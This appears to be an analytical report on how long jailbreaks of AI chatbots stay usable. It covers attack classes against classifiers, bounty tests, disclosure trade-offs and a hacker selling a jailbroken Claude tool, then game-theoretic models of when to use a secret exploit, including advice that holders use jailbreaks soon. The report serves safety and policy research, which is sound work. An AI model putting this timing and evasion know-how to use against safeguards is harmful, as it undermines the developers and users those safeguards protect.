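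The weekly retrained classifier caught few wholly new attacks. When the researchers tried two families of computer-generated jailbreaks unlike anything in the data, it caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. For such cases they built a second detector, which tests what a prompt does, regardless of its wording. When the chatbot gives a harmful answer, this detector replaces the request inside the prompt with ten other harmful requests and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the answers. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It raises more false alarms than the classifier, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts. It also can't detect a jailbreak until the jailbreak has worked at least once.

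The slow change is partly due to how Piet and colleagues built their data. They drew 3,000 examples from only 76 distinct jailbreaks found on the website. For about half the draws, a jailbreak's chance of selection depended on its total votes, so old favourites kept appearing whether or not they still worked on any chatbot. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier or try to get round it. People who copy prompts from websites may behave like that, but a determined attacker changes a prompt that fails. A company's classifier probably faces faster change than this one did.

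### A prompt, a technique and the next jailbreak

How long a jailbreak lasts depends on whether "jailbreak" means a particular prompt, the technique behind it, or an attacker's ability to jailbreak the model at all. A fix can stop a particular prompt from working within days but barely affect an attacker's ability to jailbreak the model in other ways.

A case from June 2026 gives a rough idea of how long a reported jailbreak lasts when the developer treats it as urgent. On 9 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards.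 Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public could therefore have used the jailbreak for about three days. The controls lasted 18 days, but that included the government's review, so the retraining may have been much quicker.

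Techniques can last much longer than prompts. In the last month of Piet and colleagues' data, the classifier trained only on the first month still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks, so most of the later prompts evidently resembled earlier ones. A technique can even keep working after it is published. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which an expert used an already public weakness to get past the biological misuse safeguards of one leading company's model in ten minutes.

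To stop a jailbreak technique, a developer may have to change what its classifiers take as input. Anthropic trained its first-generation constitutional classifiers on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. They checked prompts and answers separately, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that this left them open to two classes of attack. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless, and in the other, the model disguises its answer. Anthropic replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt, and successful attacks in human tests fell by more than half. This came closer to eliminating a class of weakness than blocking known prompts would have, though many attacks still got through.

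The new classifier needed 50% more computing, so Anthropic added a lightweight first check, which reads signals the model already produces internally as it writes, and sent only suspicious exchanges on for closer inspection. The finished system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

### What it takes to find a replacement

After developers fix a jailbreak, an attacker has to find another. The most useful kind is a universal jailbreak, which works for many different harmful requests. By the time of its report, the UK AI Security Institute had found one for every system it had tested, but the effort required had grown. One model took ten minutes to jailbreak, while another released six months later took more than seven hours of expert work and required a new jailbreak. The institute thinks a novice would need far longer.

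These figures come from one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, puts the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

Suppose an attacker needs *S* days to find a jailbreak, the developer needs *R* days to notice and stop it, and the attacker starts searching again only when the old one fails. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for a share *R* / (*R* + *S*) of the time. If the search takes one day and the repair takes a week, that share is seven-eighths. If the search takes a month instead, the share is about a fifth. An attacker who finds the next jailbreak before the old one fails has a working one for more of the time. Faster repairs and harder searches both reduce the share, but when replacements take only minutes to find, even a same-day repair leaves the model vulnerable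 nearly all the time.

Anthropic's bounty programmes suggest that developers can make jailbreaks much harder to find. In an early programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype of the classifiers. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025 the company opened a week-long public challenge with eight levels, each posing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear question. Someone passed all eight after about 3,700 hours of combined effort, according to Anthropic's Jan Leike in The Decoder (2025). *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which hosted the challenge, reports 339 participants and four winning teams, who shared $55,000. One of those teams had found a universal jailbreak.

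The second generation of classifiers, from January 2026, did better. In 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Outsiders as well as Anthropic's own testers tried to break the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on it, credits the UK institute, its American counterpart and the research group FAR.AI with testing various versions.

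The totals from these programmes are hard to compare with the institute's seven hours. The 3,700 hours include the time of hundreds of people who failed or tried the same ideas, while the institute timed experts who succeeded. A skilled team might have needed far less time to pass Anthropic's challenge.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) instead estimates what an attacker would have to pay to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It describes a test of four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. One test sets only a minimum price for jailbreaking the latter two, but the gap shows how much the value of a secret jailbreak depends on the model. If anyone can replace a jailbreak for $300, its holder loses little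 when the developer fixes it.

A replacement may also be less useful than the jailbreak it replaces. Some of the jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's first classifiers cut the model's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. But the UK institute found that the answers it got with its universal jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so developers can't count on jailbreaks making a model less accurate.

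### Why some jailbreaks survive disclosure

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall or repair their copies. Users can switch off any separate filter and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. A jailbreak for such a model works for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model, though few attackers need a jailbreak. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

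Open models also limit how long a jailbreak for a closed model stays valuable. The UK institute's report put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months, so if an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret for a year, a downloadable model may by then give the same help without a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks also takes into account what other tools can do. In one example, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, the jailbreak would have given an attacker an ability that no other tool offered. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gets the lowest rating, even if nobody has repaired the model.

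When a jailbreak of a closed model keeps working for a long time, the usual reason is that the developer has put little effort into fixing it. The UK institute found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, publicly available jailbreaks. It also found that a model's resistance to attack depended on how much work the company had put into its defences, and had almost no link to its general ability.

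Companies could share some of that work. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied defences that change a model's input, across 82 models from 24 providers. A defence developed for one model tended to work on others that answered questions in a similar way, even when they came from different companies. Defences developed for three representative models were enough to cover the whole group. A company that is slow to fix jailbreaks could therefore use some fixes developed by others, if someone tells it about them.

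Other jailbreaks last because fixing them would make the model less useful. Security professionals and criminals both look for software flaws, so a classifier that blocks everything a criminal might ask also blocks much legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to stop many requests that were probably harmless. The classifier it added after the Amazon report flags still more of these requests during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to an older model. Anthropic said it would work on reducing these false alarms. It reports that it has since retrained Fable 5's separate biology classifiers to block many fewer harmless requests. Whenever a developer loosens a classifier, an old jailbreak may start working again.

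The hardest jailbreaks to fix exploit a basic ability the model needs for its ordinary work. Anthropic's draft scale allows a higher severity rating for these jailbreaks because fixing them may take a long time.

### Private reporting and publication

A private report gives the developer time to train a classifier before others can copy the prompt. The flaw is also easier to keep secret during the repair than one in ordinary software, where attackers can study a patch, work out the flaw and attack people who have not installed it. When a company changes a classifier on its own servers, outsiders see only that some prompts no longer work, and no unrepaired copies remain in use.

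Bounties can bring in reports even earlier. In one later programme, Anthropic invited researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet deployed. A jailbreak found and fixed at that stage never works on the public version.

Supporters of publication can point out that a private report usually reaches only one company, while publication informs all of them and pressures the slow ones. Publication also gives researchers material for building defences. Piet and colleagues could not have built their classifier without websites where people openly posted jailbreaks.

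Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's claims about its own product. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic also played down the Amazon finding, saying that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company may well be right, but readers cannot check without the prompts. Secrecy can even hinder the developer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so Anthropic had to state its own understanding of the problem.

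The case for publicly disclosing flaws in ordinary software is strong, partly because users can protect themselves by installing a patch. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government has taken the same position. But users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install, so publishing a working jailbreak prompt before the developer fixes the flaw mainly helps people who want to misuse it. For open-weight models, there may be no fix. Publication then does lasting damage in principle, but little in practice if the safeguards were already easy to remove.

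The best policy for a hosted model is probably to report a jailbreak privately and publish it after the repair, with enough detail for other developers to recognise the technique. Anthropic did something similar when it announced the replacement for its first classifiers and described the two classes of attack on the originals in the same post. This policy works only if the developer acts on private reports, and Anthropic's draft severity scale could weaken its reason to do so. The scale gives a jailbreak the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but Anthropic also plans to use the ratings to decide how urgently to respond, so a researcher who reports privately may wait longer for a repair than one who publishes.

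Some people who find jailbreaks won't disclose them. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. A seller like this earns money only while the jailbreak works, so he has a strong reason to hide it from the developer. The developer then has to notice the misuse itself or hope that someone else finds and reports the same weakness.

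## When to use an exploit that use may spoil

A hacker who sells access to a jailbroken chatbot has little reason to hold back, because a day's access earns about as much this month as it will next month. A government with a secret way into a rival's computers has a harder choice, because it may gain little by using the exploit in a quiet year and a great deal in a crisis, but the rival may have repaired the flaw by then.

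*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a short formula for deciding when to use such an exploit. Axelrod and Iliev developed it for computer attacks, but it applies to any advantage that may disappear once used.

### The formula

Time passes in equal periods, say years. Each year the holder learns the current stakes, *s*, which measure how much they would gain by using the exploit now, but they know only how likely each level of stakes is in later years. The holder picks a threshold, *T*, and uses the exploit whenever *s* is at least *T*. Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and *G*(*T*) is the average gain when they do.

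*P* is persistence, the exploit's chance of lasting the year if unused, and *S* is stealth, its chance if used. With a discount rate *w* of 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today. *V* is what a working exploit is worth to its holder before they learn this year's stakes, counting all its possible future uses.

If the stakes reach the threshold, the holder uses the exploit and gains *G*(*T*) on average. With probability *S* they still have a working exploit next year, which is then worth *V* again. This branch is worth *G*(*T*) + *wSV*. If the stakes fall short, the holder gains nothing this year and keeps the exploit with probability *P*, so waiting is worth *wPV*. Weighting each branch by its probability gives

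*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] *wPV*.

*V* appears on both sides because a holder whose exploit survives is back in the same position a year later. Moving every term with *V* to the left and dividing gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *w*(*P* − *S*)].

The numerator is the expected gain per year. In the denominator, 1 − *wP* reflects the value the holder loses each year even if it waits, and the rest is the extra loss from use. The best threshold maximizes *V*.

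Comparing use with waiting gives that threshold more quickly. Once the holder knows this year's stakes, using the exploit is worth *s* + *wSV* and waiting is worth *wPV*. The holder should therefore use it when *s* is at least *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. This threshold is the added risk of losing the exploit by using it, multiplied by what the exploit would have been worth next year.

### An example with a die

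Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, so they are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Axelrod and Iliev set *w* at 0.9 and assume that using the exploit halves its chance of surviving the year, so *S* = *P*/2.

Take a persistence of 0.8 and a threshold of 3. The holder uses the exploit on four of the six faces, with an average gain of 4.5, so the top line is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. The bottom line is 0.28 + 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.52. The exploit is worth 3 / 0.52, or 5.77. The same calculation for every threshold gives:

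| Threshold | Chance of use each year | Average gain from use | Value at *P* = 0.8 | Value at *P* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/6 | 3.5 | 5.47 | **4.27** |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 5.75 | 4.22 |
| 3 | 4/6 | 4.5 | **5.77** | 3.95 |
| 4 | 3/6 | 5.0 | 5.43 | 3.42 |
| 5 | 2/6 | 5.5 | 4.58 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 2.94 | 1.49 |

At a persistence of 0.8, the expected loss from using the exploit is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77 = 2.08. A roll of 2 is slightly less than that, so the holder should wait for a 3 or more. At a persistence of 0.4, the expected loss is only 0.77, which every roll exceeds, so the holder should use the exploit at once.

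Small errors in deciding how long to wait hardly matter here. At the higher persistence, a holder who acts on a 2 loses almost nothing compared with one who waits for a 3, but one who holds out for a 6 loses about half the exploit's value.

### What makes waiting worthwhile

High persistence favours waiting because the exploit will probably still work when a better opportunity comes. In the die example, the best threshold rises to 4 if an unused exploit never expires.

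High stealth favours early use, since the holder can probably use the exploit again. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold is 3 when stealth is 0.4 or less, 2 when it is 0.5 or 0.6, and 1 when it is 0.7 or more. If using the exploit adds no risk of losing it, *S* equals *P* and the holder has no reason to wait.

Rare but very large stakes also favour waiting. Suppose the six faces are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4. The holder should now wait for at least an 8, using the exploit on three faces instead of four. International politics probably resembles this die more than an ordinary one, because a war matters far more than a typical year's disputes. But the stakes hardly change for a thief who sells stolen card numbers, so waiting only delays the income and risks losing it.

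Defenders can use the same reasoning. Axelrod and Iliev warn them not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see in quiet times, because a rival with a durable exploit may be saving it.

### Stuxnet and three other cases

Axelrod and Iliev tested the model on Stuxnet, a computer worm that got into the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of its 5,000 centrifuges. They take the attackers to be the United States and Israel.

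The worm relied on four zero-days, so a repair to any one of them could have spoiled the attack. If each had a 90% chance of surviving the year, independently of the others, the chance of all four surviving was only 66%. The worm's stealth was high, and it went undetected for 17 months. It ran some centrifuges too fast in short bursts, which damaged them without destroying them, while the control panel showed nothing unusual. The stakes were also high, because delaying Iran's programme was worth most before Iran had enough enriched uranium for a weapon.

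Low persistence, high stealth and high stakes all favor using the worm immediately, and Axelrod and Iliev think that is what happened. This is a weak test because they estimated the worm's qualities after they knew how the attackers had used it. They also don't say when the worm was ready, so readers can't tell from their account whether the attackers waited.

The same problem affects two of Axelrod and Iliev's other cases. In an attack they attribute to Iran, malware spread to 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which noticed promptly and cleaned up within days. They say high stakes explain the early use of a weapon with so little stealth. For routine Chinese espionage, where the stakes seem modest, their explanation is either low persistence or high stealth against careless targets. Almost any early attack can be made to look sensible by adjusting the stakes, stealth and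 persistence assigned to it.

Their fourth case is more informative because the country acted against the model's recommendation. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China abruptly stopped exporting rare earths, materials that electronics makers need. Japan released him within three days. But China had controlled 97% of world exports, and importers then invested in other sources to avoid being put under the same pressure again. The advantage could have lasted for years unused, and an open embargo had almost no stealth, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for a more important dispute. That seems right if one was likely to come, which is a political judgement that the formula does not provide.

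### Losses after discovery

Stuxnet's code eventually escaped from Natanz. This alerted the operators of power plants and other infrastructure to a danger that many had thought hypothetical, and it exposed industrial sabotage that others could cite as a precedent. Axelrod and Iliev say that the attackers should have counted these effects in *G*(*T*), but may have underweighted them because they did not expect the code to escape.

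In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin think that losses need their own term. They also find "stakes" too vague to measure, since politicians tend to call every situation high-stakes. They object, too, that the model treats each year's stakes as independent of the previous year's, whereas a crisis usually grows out of earlier events.

Their alternative drops the threshold and asks on what date to deploy the weapon. From then on, the attacker collects a gain, *G*, in every period until the victim discovers the attack, and suffers a loss, *L*, in every period afterwards. If both stay constant and the attacker deploys at once, the weapon is worth

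*G* + the sum over later periods *t* of *w*^*t* [*G* *S*^*t* + *L*(1 − *S*^*t*)],

where *L* is negative and *S*^*t* is the chance that the attack is still secret after *t* periods.

The Stuxnet example assumes a gain of 5, a loss of −2, a stealth of 0.8 and a discount rate of 0.9. The expected gains after the first period and the expected losses are each about 12.9 and cancel out. This leaves the gain of 5 from the first period, so the attacker should deploy. With a loss of −3, the total would be about −1.4, and the attacker should never deploy.

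Paulson and Griffin prove that this all-or-nothing rule holds whenever gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily. Waiting cannot improve a good attack or make a bad one worthwhile. Their formula contains a mistake, because it counts later gains and losses in full even if the exploit has stopped working before the chosen date. If gains and losses are constant, the rule still holds after this is corrected, so the attacker acts immediately or not at all, regardless of the exploit's persistence.

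In their model, waiting can be worthwhile only if the gains may change. They therefore simulated gains that move up or down at random over ten periods. With small movements, it was always best to release Stuxnet immediately. With movements five times as large, immediate release was best in only about 35% of runs. But they picked the best date in each run after seeing how the gains had developed, which no attacker can do. The simulation shows that a changing situation can make delay valuable, but the holder can't use it to decide when to act. The holder can use a threshold for that, which is a good reason to keep Axelrod and Iliev's model and subtract the expected losses from the stakes.

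### When the victim can use the exploit too

A victim who records an attack may learn the exploit from it and use it against the attacker or somebody else. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017), in *How Shall We Play a Game?*, call this a ricochet. They modelled two players who run the same vulnerable software. In each round, a player who knows the flaw can attack, keep the exploit in reserve, or disclose the flaw along with a patch. Neither player knows whether the other has found the flaw. A player can learn the exploit from the other's attack or, more slowly, by studying the other's patch.

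Bao and colleagues found a case in which neither side should attack, contrary to an earlier model's result that at least one always should. The first player is much better at finding flaws but has far more to lose, and the second has a 90% chance of capturing and reusing an attack. If the first player attacks, it will probably lose more to the reused exploit than it gains. If it keeps the exploit in reserve, the second may find the flaw and attack. Both players do best to disclose the flaw as soon as they find it. Building an exploit from the patch takes 20 rounds, and both can finish patching within ten, so disclosure doesn't help either side attack.

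In this example, peace depended on both the risk of a ricochet and the second player's fast patching. When a ricochet was impossible, both players attacked as soon as they could. When a ricochet was still possible but the second player patched more slowly, the first player attacked.

In the die example, suppose persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4, and each attack risks a ricochet, with an expected loss of 2 from reuse. The best threshold then rises from 3 to 4, and the exploit's value falls from 5.77 to 3.26.

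That added drawback disappears if the rival already has the exploit, because an attack then gives nothing away. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, ran the game on a case modelled on EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that became public in 2017. The players are a government whose exploit was stolen and a hacker who may have obtained it. The government stands to lose ten times as much from an attack as the hacker does. When the government used a standard severity score, it put the chance that the hacker had a working exploit at 55% and held back until the exploit leaked in round 31. When it used the researchers' own estimate, which started at 94%, it acted more aggressively and did 10% better.

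The researchers chose the losses themselves, so the 10% means little outside their simulation. Their estimate also measures the chance that anyone will develop a working exploit for a flaw, and even if someone does, a particular rival may not have one.

Bao and colleagues also tried their method on the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which automated systems attacked and patched one another's software. They recalculated the score of the third-place team, Shellphish, as if it had followed their strategy, and it rose from 254,452 to 268,543 points, enough for second place. But they kept the other teams' moves unchanged, and part of the improvement came from withdrawing patches that lost more points than they saved.

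An exploit can be turned back on its user only if the user shares the weakness. Kellin Pelrine did not face this risk when he played the ring trick against KataGo, because even a novice can defend against it. The owner of a rival Go program would have faced it, since that program might lose to the same trick.

### How long software exploits last

A holder needs estimates of persistence and stealth to apply the formula. The best-known figures for persistence come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), the source of the 6.9-year average life that Hall and Rowe cite. For this study, Ablon and Bogart, of the research organisation RAND, obtained the records of a group of exploit developers.

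A quarter of the exploits lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years. Neither the type of flaw nor the software it was in reliably predicted how long an exploit would last. Exploits that the group had bought lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people already knew about them.

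If an exploit is equally likely to fail in every year of its life, an average life of 6.9 years implies a persistence of about 0.87. For the bought exploits, persistence is 0.49. Some people in the trade thought even that was too high. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that supplies zero-days, put the average life nearer one year and the maximum at three, which would make persistence about 0.37.

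Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's sample was small and possibly unusual, and that the study counted how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about rivals who find a flaw and keep quiet. Public disclosure is the right thing to count when estimating persistence, because it leads to a patch. It is much less useful for estimating the danger of a ricochet, which depends on what a rival secretly knows.

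Stealth is harder to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev use the average duration of a zero-day attack, 312 days, as a benchmark, which would imply a yearly stealth of about 0.31 on the same assumption. That average leaves out attacks that nobody ever discovered. An exploit can also keep working long after it is discovered, because users install patches slowly. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, assume from earlier data that a typical patch takes about 100 days to reach half the vulnerable systems. The same exploit may therefore have much higher stealth against a careless target than against a careful one.

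### Whether AI search shortens these lives

RAND's figures end in 2016, when people did most of the skilled searching. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that a growing market for zero-days would lower persistence, because more searchers would find the same flaws. AI could have the same effect on a larger scale. If others rediscover 5.8% of a stock of zero-days each year, and AI makes the search ten times as intense, they would rediscover about 45% a year.

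That calculation assumes that the extra searching is as likely to find a given secret flaw as the old searching was, which may not be true. In Lohn and Jackson's model, simple automated testing, which feeds a program random variations of its input, runs out of new flaws within months, while people hunting for rewards keep finding them for years. If AI searches as creatively as people do and the supply of flaws is very large, it could find many without finding the one a government is hiding. On the other hand, Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public searchers rarely found the same flaws partly because they used different methods. AI models that can do the work of skilled analysts may remove some of that difference.

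In October 2026, PHP, the programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, turned out to have two flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) counts the pair, known as PHP2Shell, among that month's AI-discovered flaws. The affected versions go back to PHP 5.4.0, released in 2012 (OffSeq, *PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). Anyone secretly holding an exploit for these flaws lost much of its value on 21 October, when PHP's developers released a patch and, according to Kerner's *PHP2Shell explained* (2026), site owners around the world rushed to install it.

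Some attackers acted before the patch was released. OffSeq, a security firm that runs decoy servers to record attacks, received the first request resembling the exploit about 16 hours before the release. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes an Amazon report of an attempt on 17 October. News of the flaws had leaked early, so these attempts may have come from people who had just learned of the flaws or from someone who had known for longer. Either way, an exploit that is about to expire has very low persistence, so by the formula it is best used at once.

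The rush was small, however. OffSeq recorded only nine source addresses in the first 48 hours, and SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Perhaps few attackers had a working exploit in time, or those who did chose their targets carefully.

PHP2Shell is good evidence that AI can help expose flaws that have survived for over a decade. We can't infer much from it about the average life of an exploit, because people working without AI have also found very old flaws, and one case can't show how often this now happens. AI search is probably shortening exploits' lives, but this report has no 2026 figures comparable to RAND's to show by how much.

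### What shorter lives would change

The die example illustrates the effect. The table again assumes that *w* is 0.9, that stealth is half of persistence, and that an exploit is equally likely to fail at any time. The last two columns use the stakes that double from 1 to 32.

| Average life | Yearly persistence | Ordinary die: use from | Value | Doubling stakes: use from | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
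| 6.9 years | 0.87 | 3 | 6.2 | 16 | 22.8 |
| 1.4 years | 0.49 | 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 14.2 |
| 1 year | 0.37 | 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 12.8 |
| 1 month | almost 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 10.5 |

As exploits stay usable for less time, their holders use them sooner and each exploit is worth less. The loss of value is greatest for a holder who was waiting for a rare, important occasion. But the value does not fall to zero, because someone who has just found an exploit can still use it once.

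The result on timing depends on persistence falling further than stealth in absolute terms. AI may also help defenders notice attacks, which lowers stealth and makes an exploit more likely to be spoiled by use. With persistence fixed at 0.8, a fall in stealth from 0.6 to 0.1 cuts the exploit's value from 7.75 to 4.29 but raises the best threshold from 2 to 3. Holders therefore have more reason to use an exploit early when outsiders get better at searching, but more reason to save it for something important when the victim gets better at monitoring.

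AI may also make lost exploits easier to replace. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, argues that attackers who can quickly create a new exploit will feel less pressure to use an old one before it expires. This is plausible, but they won't necessarily attack less. If a replacement costs *c*, the holder of an exploit loses no more than *c* when it is spoiled, and gives up at most *w*(*P* − *S*)*c* by using it. When *c* is small, the holder has little to lose by either waiting or attacking, so the decision depends mostly on what an attack would achieve now and what retaliation it might bring.

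The lifetimes behind these conclusions come from ordinary software, so applying the conclusions to AI systems is an inference. The inference seems reasonable for a jailbreak of a well-defended hosted model, where quick repairs keep both persistence and stealth low over a year. Most holders should use such a jailbreak soon after finding it.

A Go program that nobody updates is at the other extreme. *P* and *S* are both close to 1, so an attacker gains nothing by holding back. The choice is harder when a system's owner rarely finds weaknesses before an attack but repairs them quickly after one. KataGo was roughly like this before Wu's retraining. The ring trick had high persistence and much lower stealth, which favors saving an exploit until the stakes are high. But researchers could train a new ring attack after each patch, so the exploit was hardly worth saving for someone with enough computing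 power.

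## How much of a secret to use in repeated play

The threshold rule treats each year as a choice between using an exploit and leaving it alone. When two sides meet many times, the holder of a secret can also use it only some of the time, or mix real uses with decoys, while the other side tries to work out the secret from the moves it sees.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of such contests in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. The reports were hard to obtain until a book collected them in 1995, according to Sorin's review of the book. Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* mentions two applications that resemble hidden exploits. A side in a conflict may be able to understand its enemy's communications, or it may have a particular type of weapon.

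### The game and a first example

Two players repeat the same small game, whose payoffs depend on a fixed fact called the state. Chance picks the state once, with odds that both players know, and only one player, the holder, learns the result. In each round both players move at the same time and then see each other's moves. Whatever the holder gains, the other player, the defender, loses. The defender doesn't see the payoffs. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) point out in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* that if the payoffs were visible, the players could quickly work out the state.

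Suppose the holder has an exploit for one of two computer systems, A or B, with even odds. Each round the holder attacks one system and the defender guards one. The attack earns 1 if the exploit fits the system and the defender is guarding the other one, and 0 otherwise. The defender sees which system the holder attacked but not whether the attack worked. The computers are only an illustration, but the payoffs are those of Aumann and Maschler's first example:

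| | Exploit fits A, defender guards B | Exploit fits A, defender guards A | Exploit fits B, defender guards B | Exploit fits B, defender guards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder attacks A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holder attacks B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A holder who uses the secret openly attacks the right system in every round. In the first round, the defender can only guess which system to guard, so the holder earns 1/2 on average. The first attack reveals the right system, so the defender guards it in every later round and the holder earns 0.

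A holder who ignores the secret tosses a coin each round to decide which system to attack. Half of these attacks go to the wrong system, and the rest succeed half the time on average, whatever the defender does, so the holder earns 1/4 per round. The defender learns nothing from the coin tosses, so the holder can keep earning 1/4 every round. After two rounds, both plans have yielded the same total, and ignoring the secret yields more in any longer game. In a very long game, the holder does no better than someone who has the exploit but doesn't know which system it fits.

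If both players know when the game will end, the holder can ignore the secret until the last round and then use it. Over *n* rounds this earns an average of (*n* + 1)/(4*n*). *Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) gives the best possible averages for one to five rounds, which with the payoffs above are 0.5, 0.375, 0.333, 0.321 and 0.307. The simple plan matches the first three and falls less than 0.01 short of the other two, where the holder does best by revealing a little information earlier.

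Using the secret at once becomes better than ignoring it if the holder is impatient enough to value a gain next round at less than half the same gain now.

### The value of a secret in the long run

Let *p* be the defender's belief, the probability they give to the first of two possible states. If the holder ignores the secret, both players in effect play an average of the two possible games, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. Let *u*(*p*) be the most the holder can guarantee per round in this average game. In the example with two systems, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 at even odds and 0 when the defender is certain.

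The holder can also reveal part of the secret by making a move more often in one state than in the other, which shifts the defender's belief. The holder can produce any set of new beliefs that average out to the old belief *p*. To produce the belief *q* with probability λ, the holder sends the matching signal with probability λ*q*/*p* in the first state and λ(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) in the second. After the signal, the holder ignores the rest of the secret and earns *u*(*q*) per round.

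The best average the holder can reach by splitting the belief like this is cav *u*(*p*), where cav *u* is the smallest concave function at or above *u*. Its graph follows the path of a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of *u*.

Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the game is exactly cav *u*(*p*). If *v*ₙ(*p*) is the value per round of a game with *n* rounds, then

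cav *u*(*p*) ≤ *v*ₙ(*p*) ≤ cav *u*(*p*) + *C*/√*n*.

With two states, *C* is 2*M*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *M* is the largest absolute payoff. In the example, *C* is 1, so over 100 rounds the secret can add at most 0.1 per round to the long-run value.

The error shrinks because the holder has only a limited amount of information to give away. The defender's belief stays between 0 and 1, and its average change in each round is zero. The squares of all its changes therefore add up to at most *p*(1 − *p*) on average, however long the game lasts. The extra gain from using the secret in any round is at most proportional to how far the move shifts the belief. Even if the holder spreads these shifts as evenly as possible over *n* rounds, each can be only about 1/√*n*.

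This bound is often loose. In the example with two systems and five rounds, the true excess is 0.057, while the bound is 0.447. But Renault describes another game in which the excess does shrink like 1/√*n*, and at even odds it approaches 0.4/√*n*.

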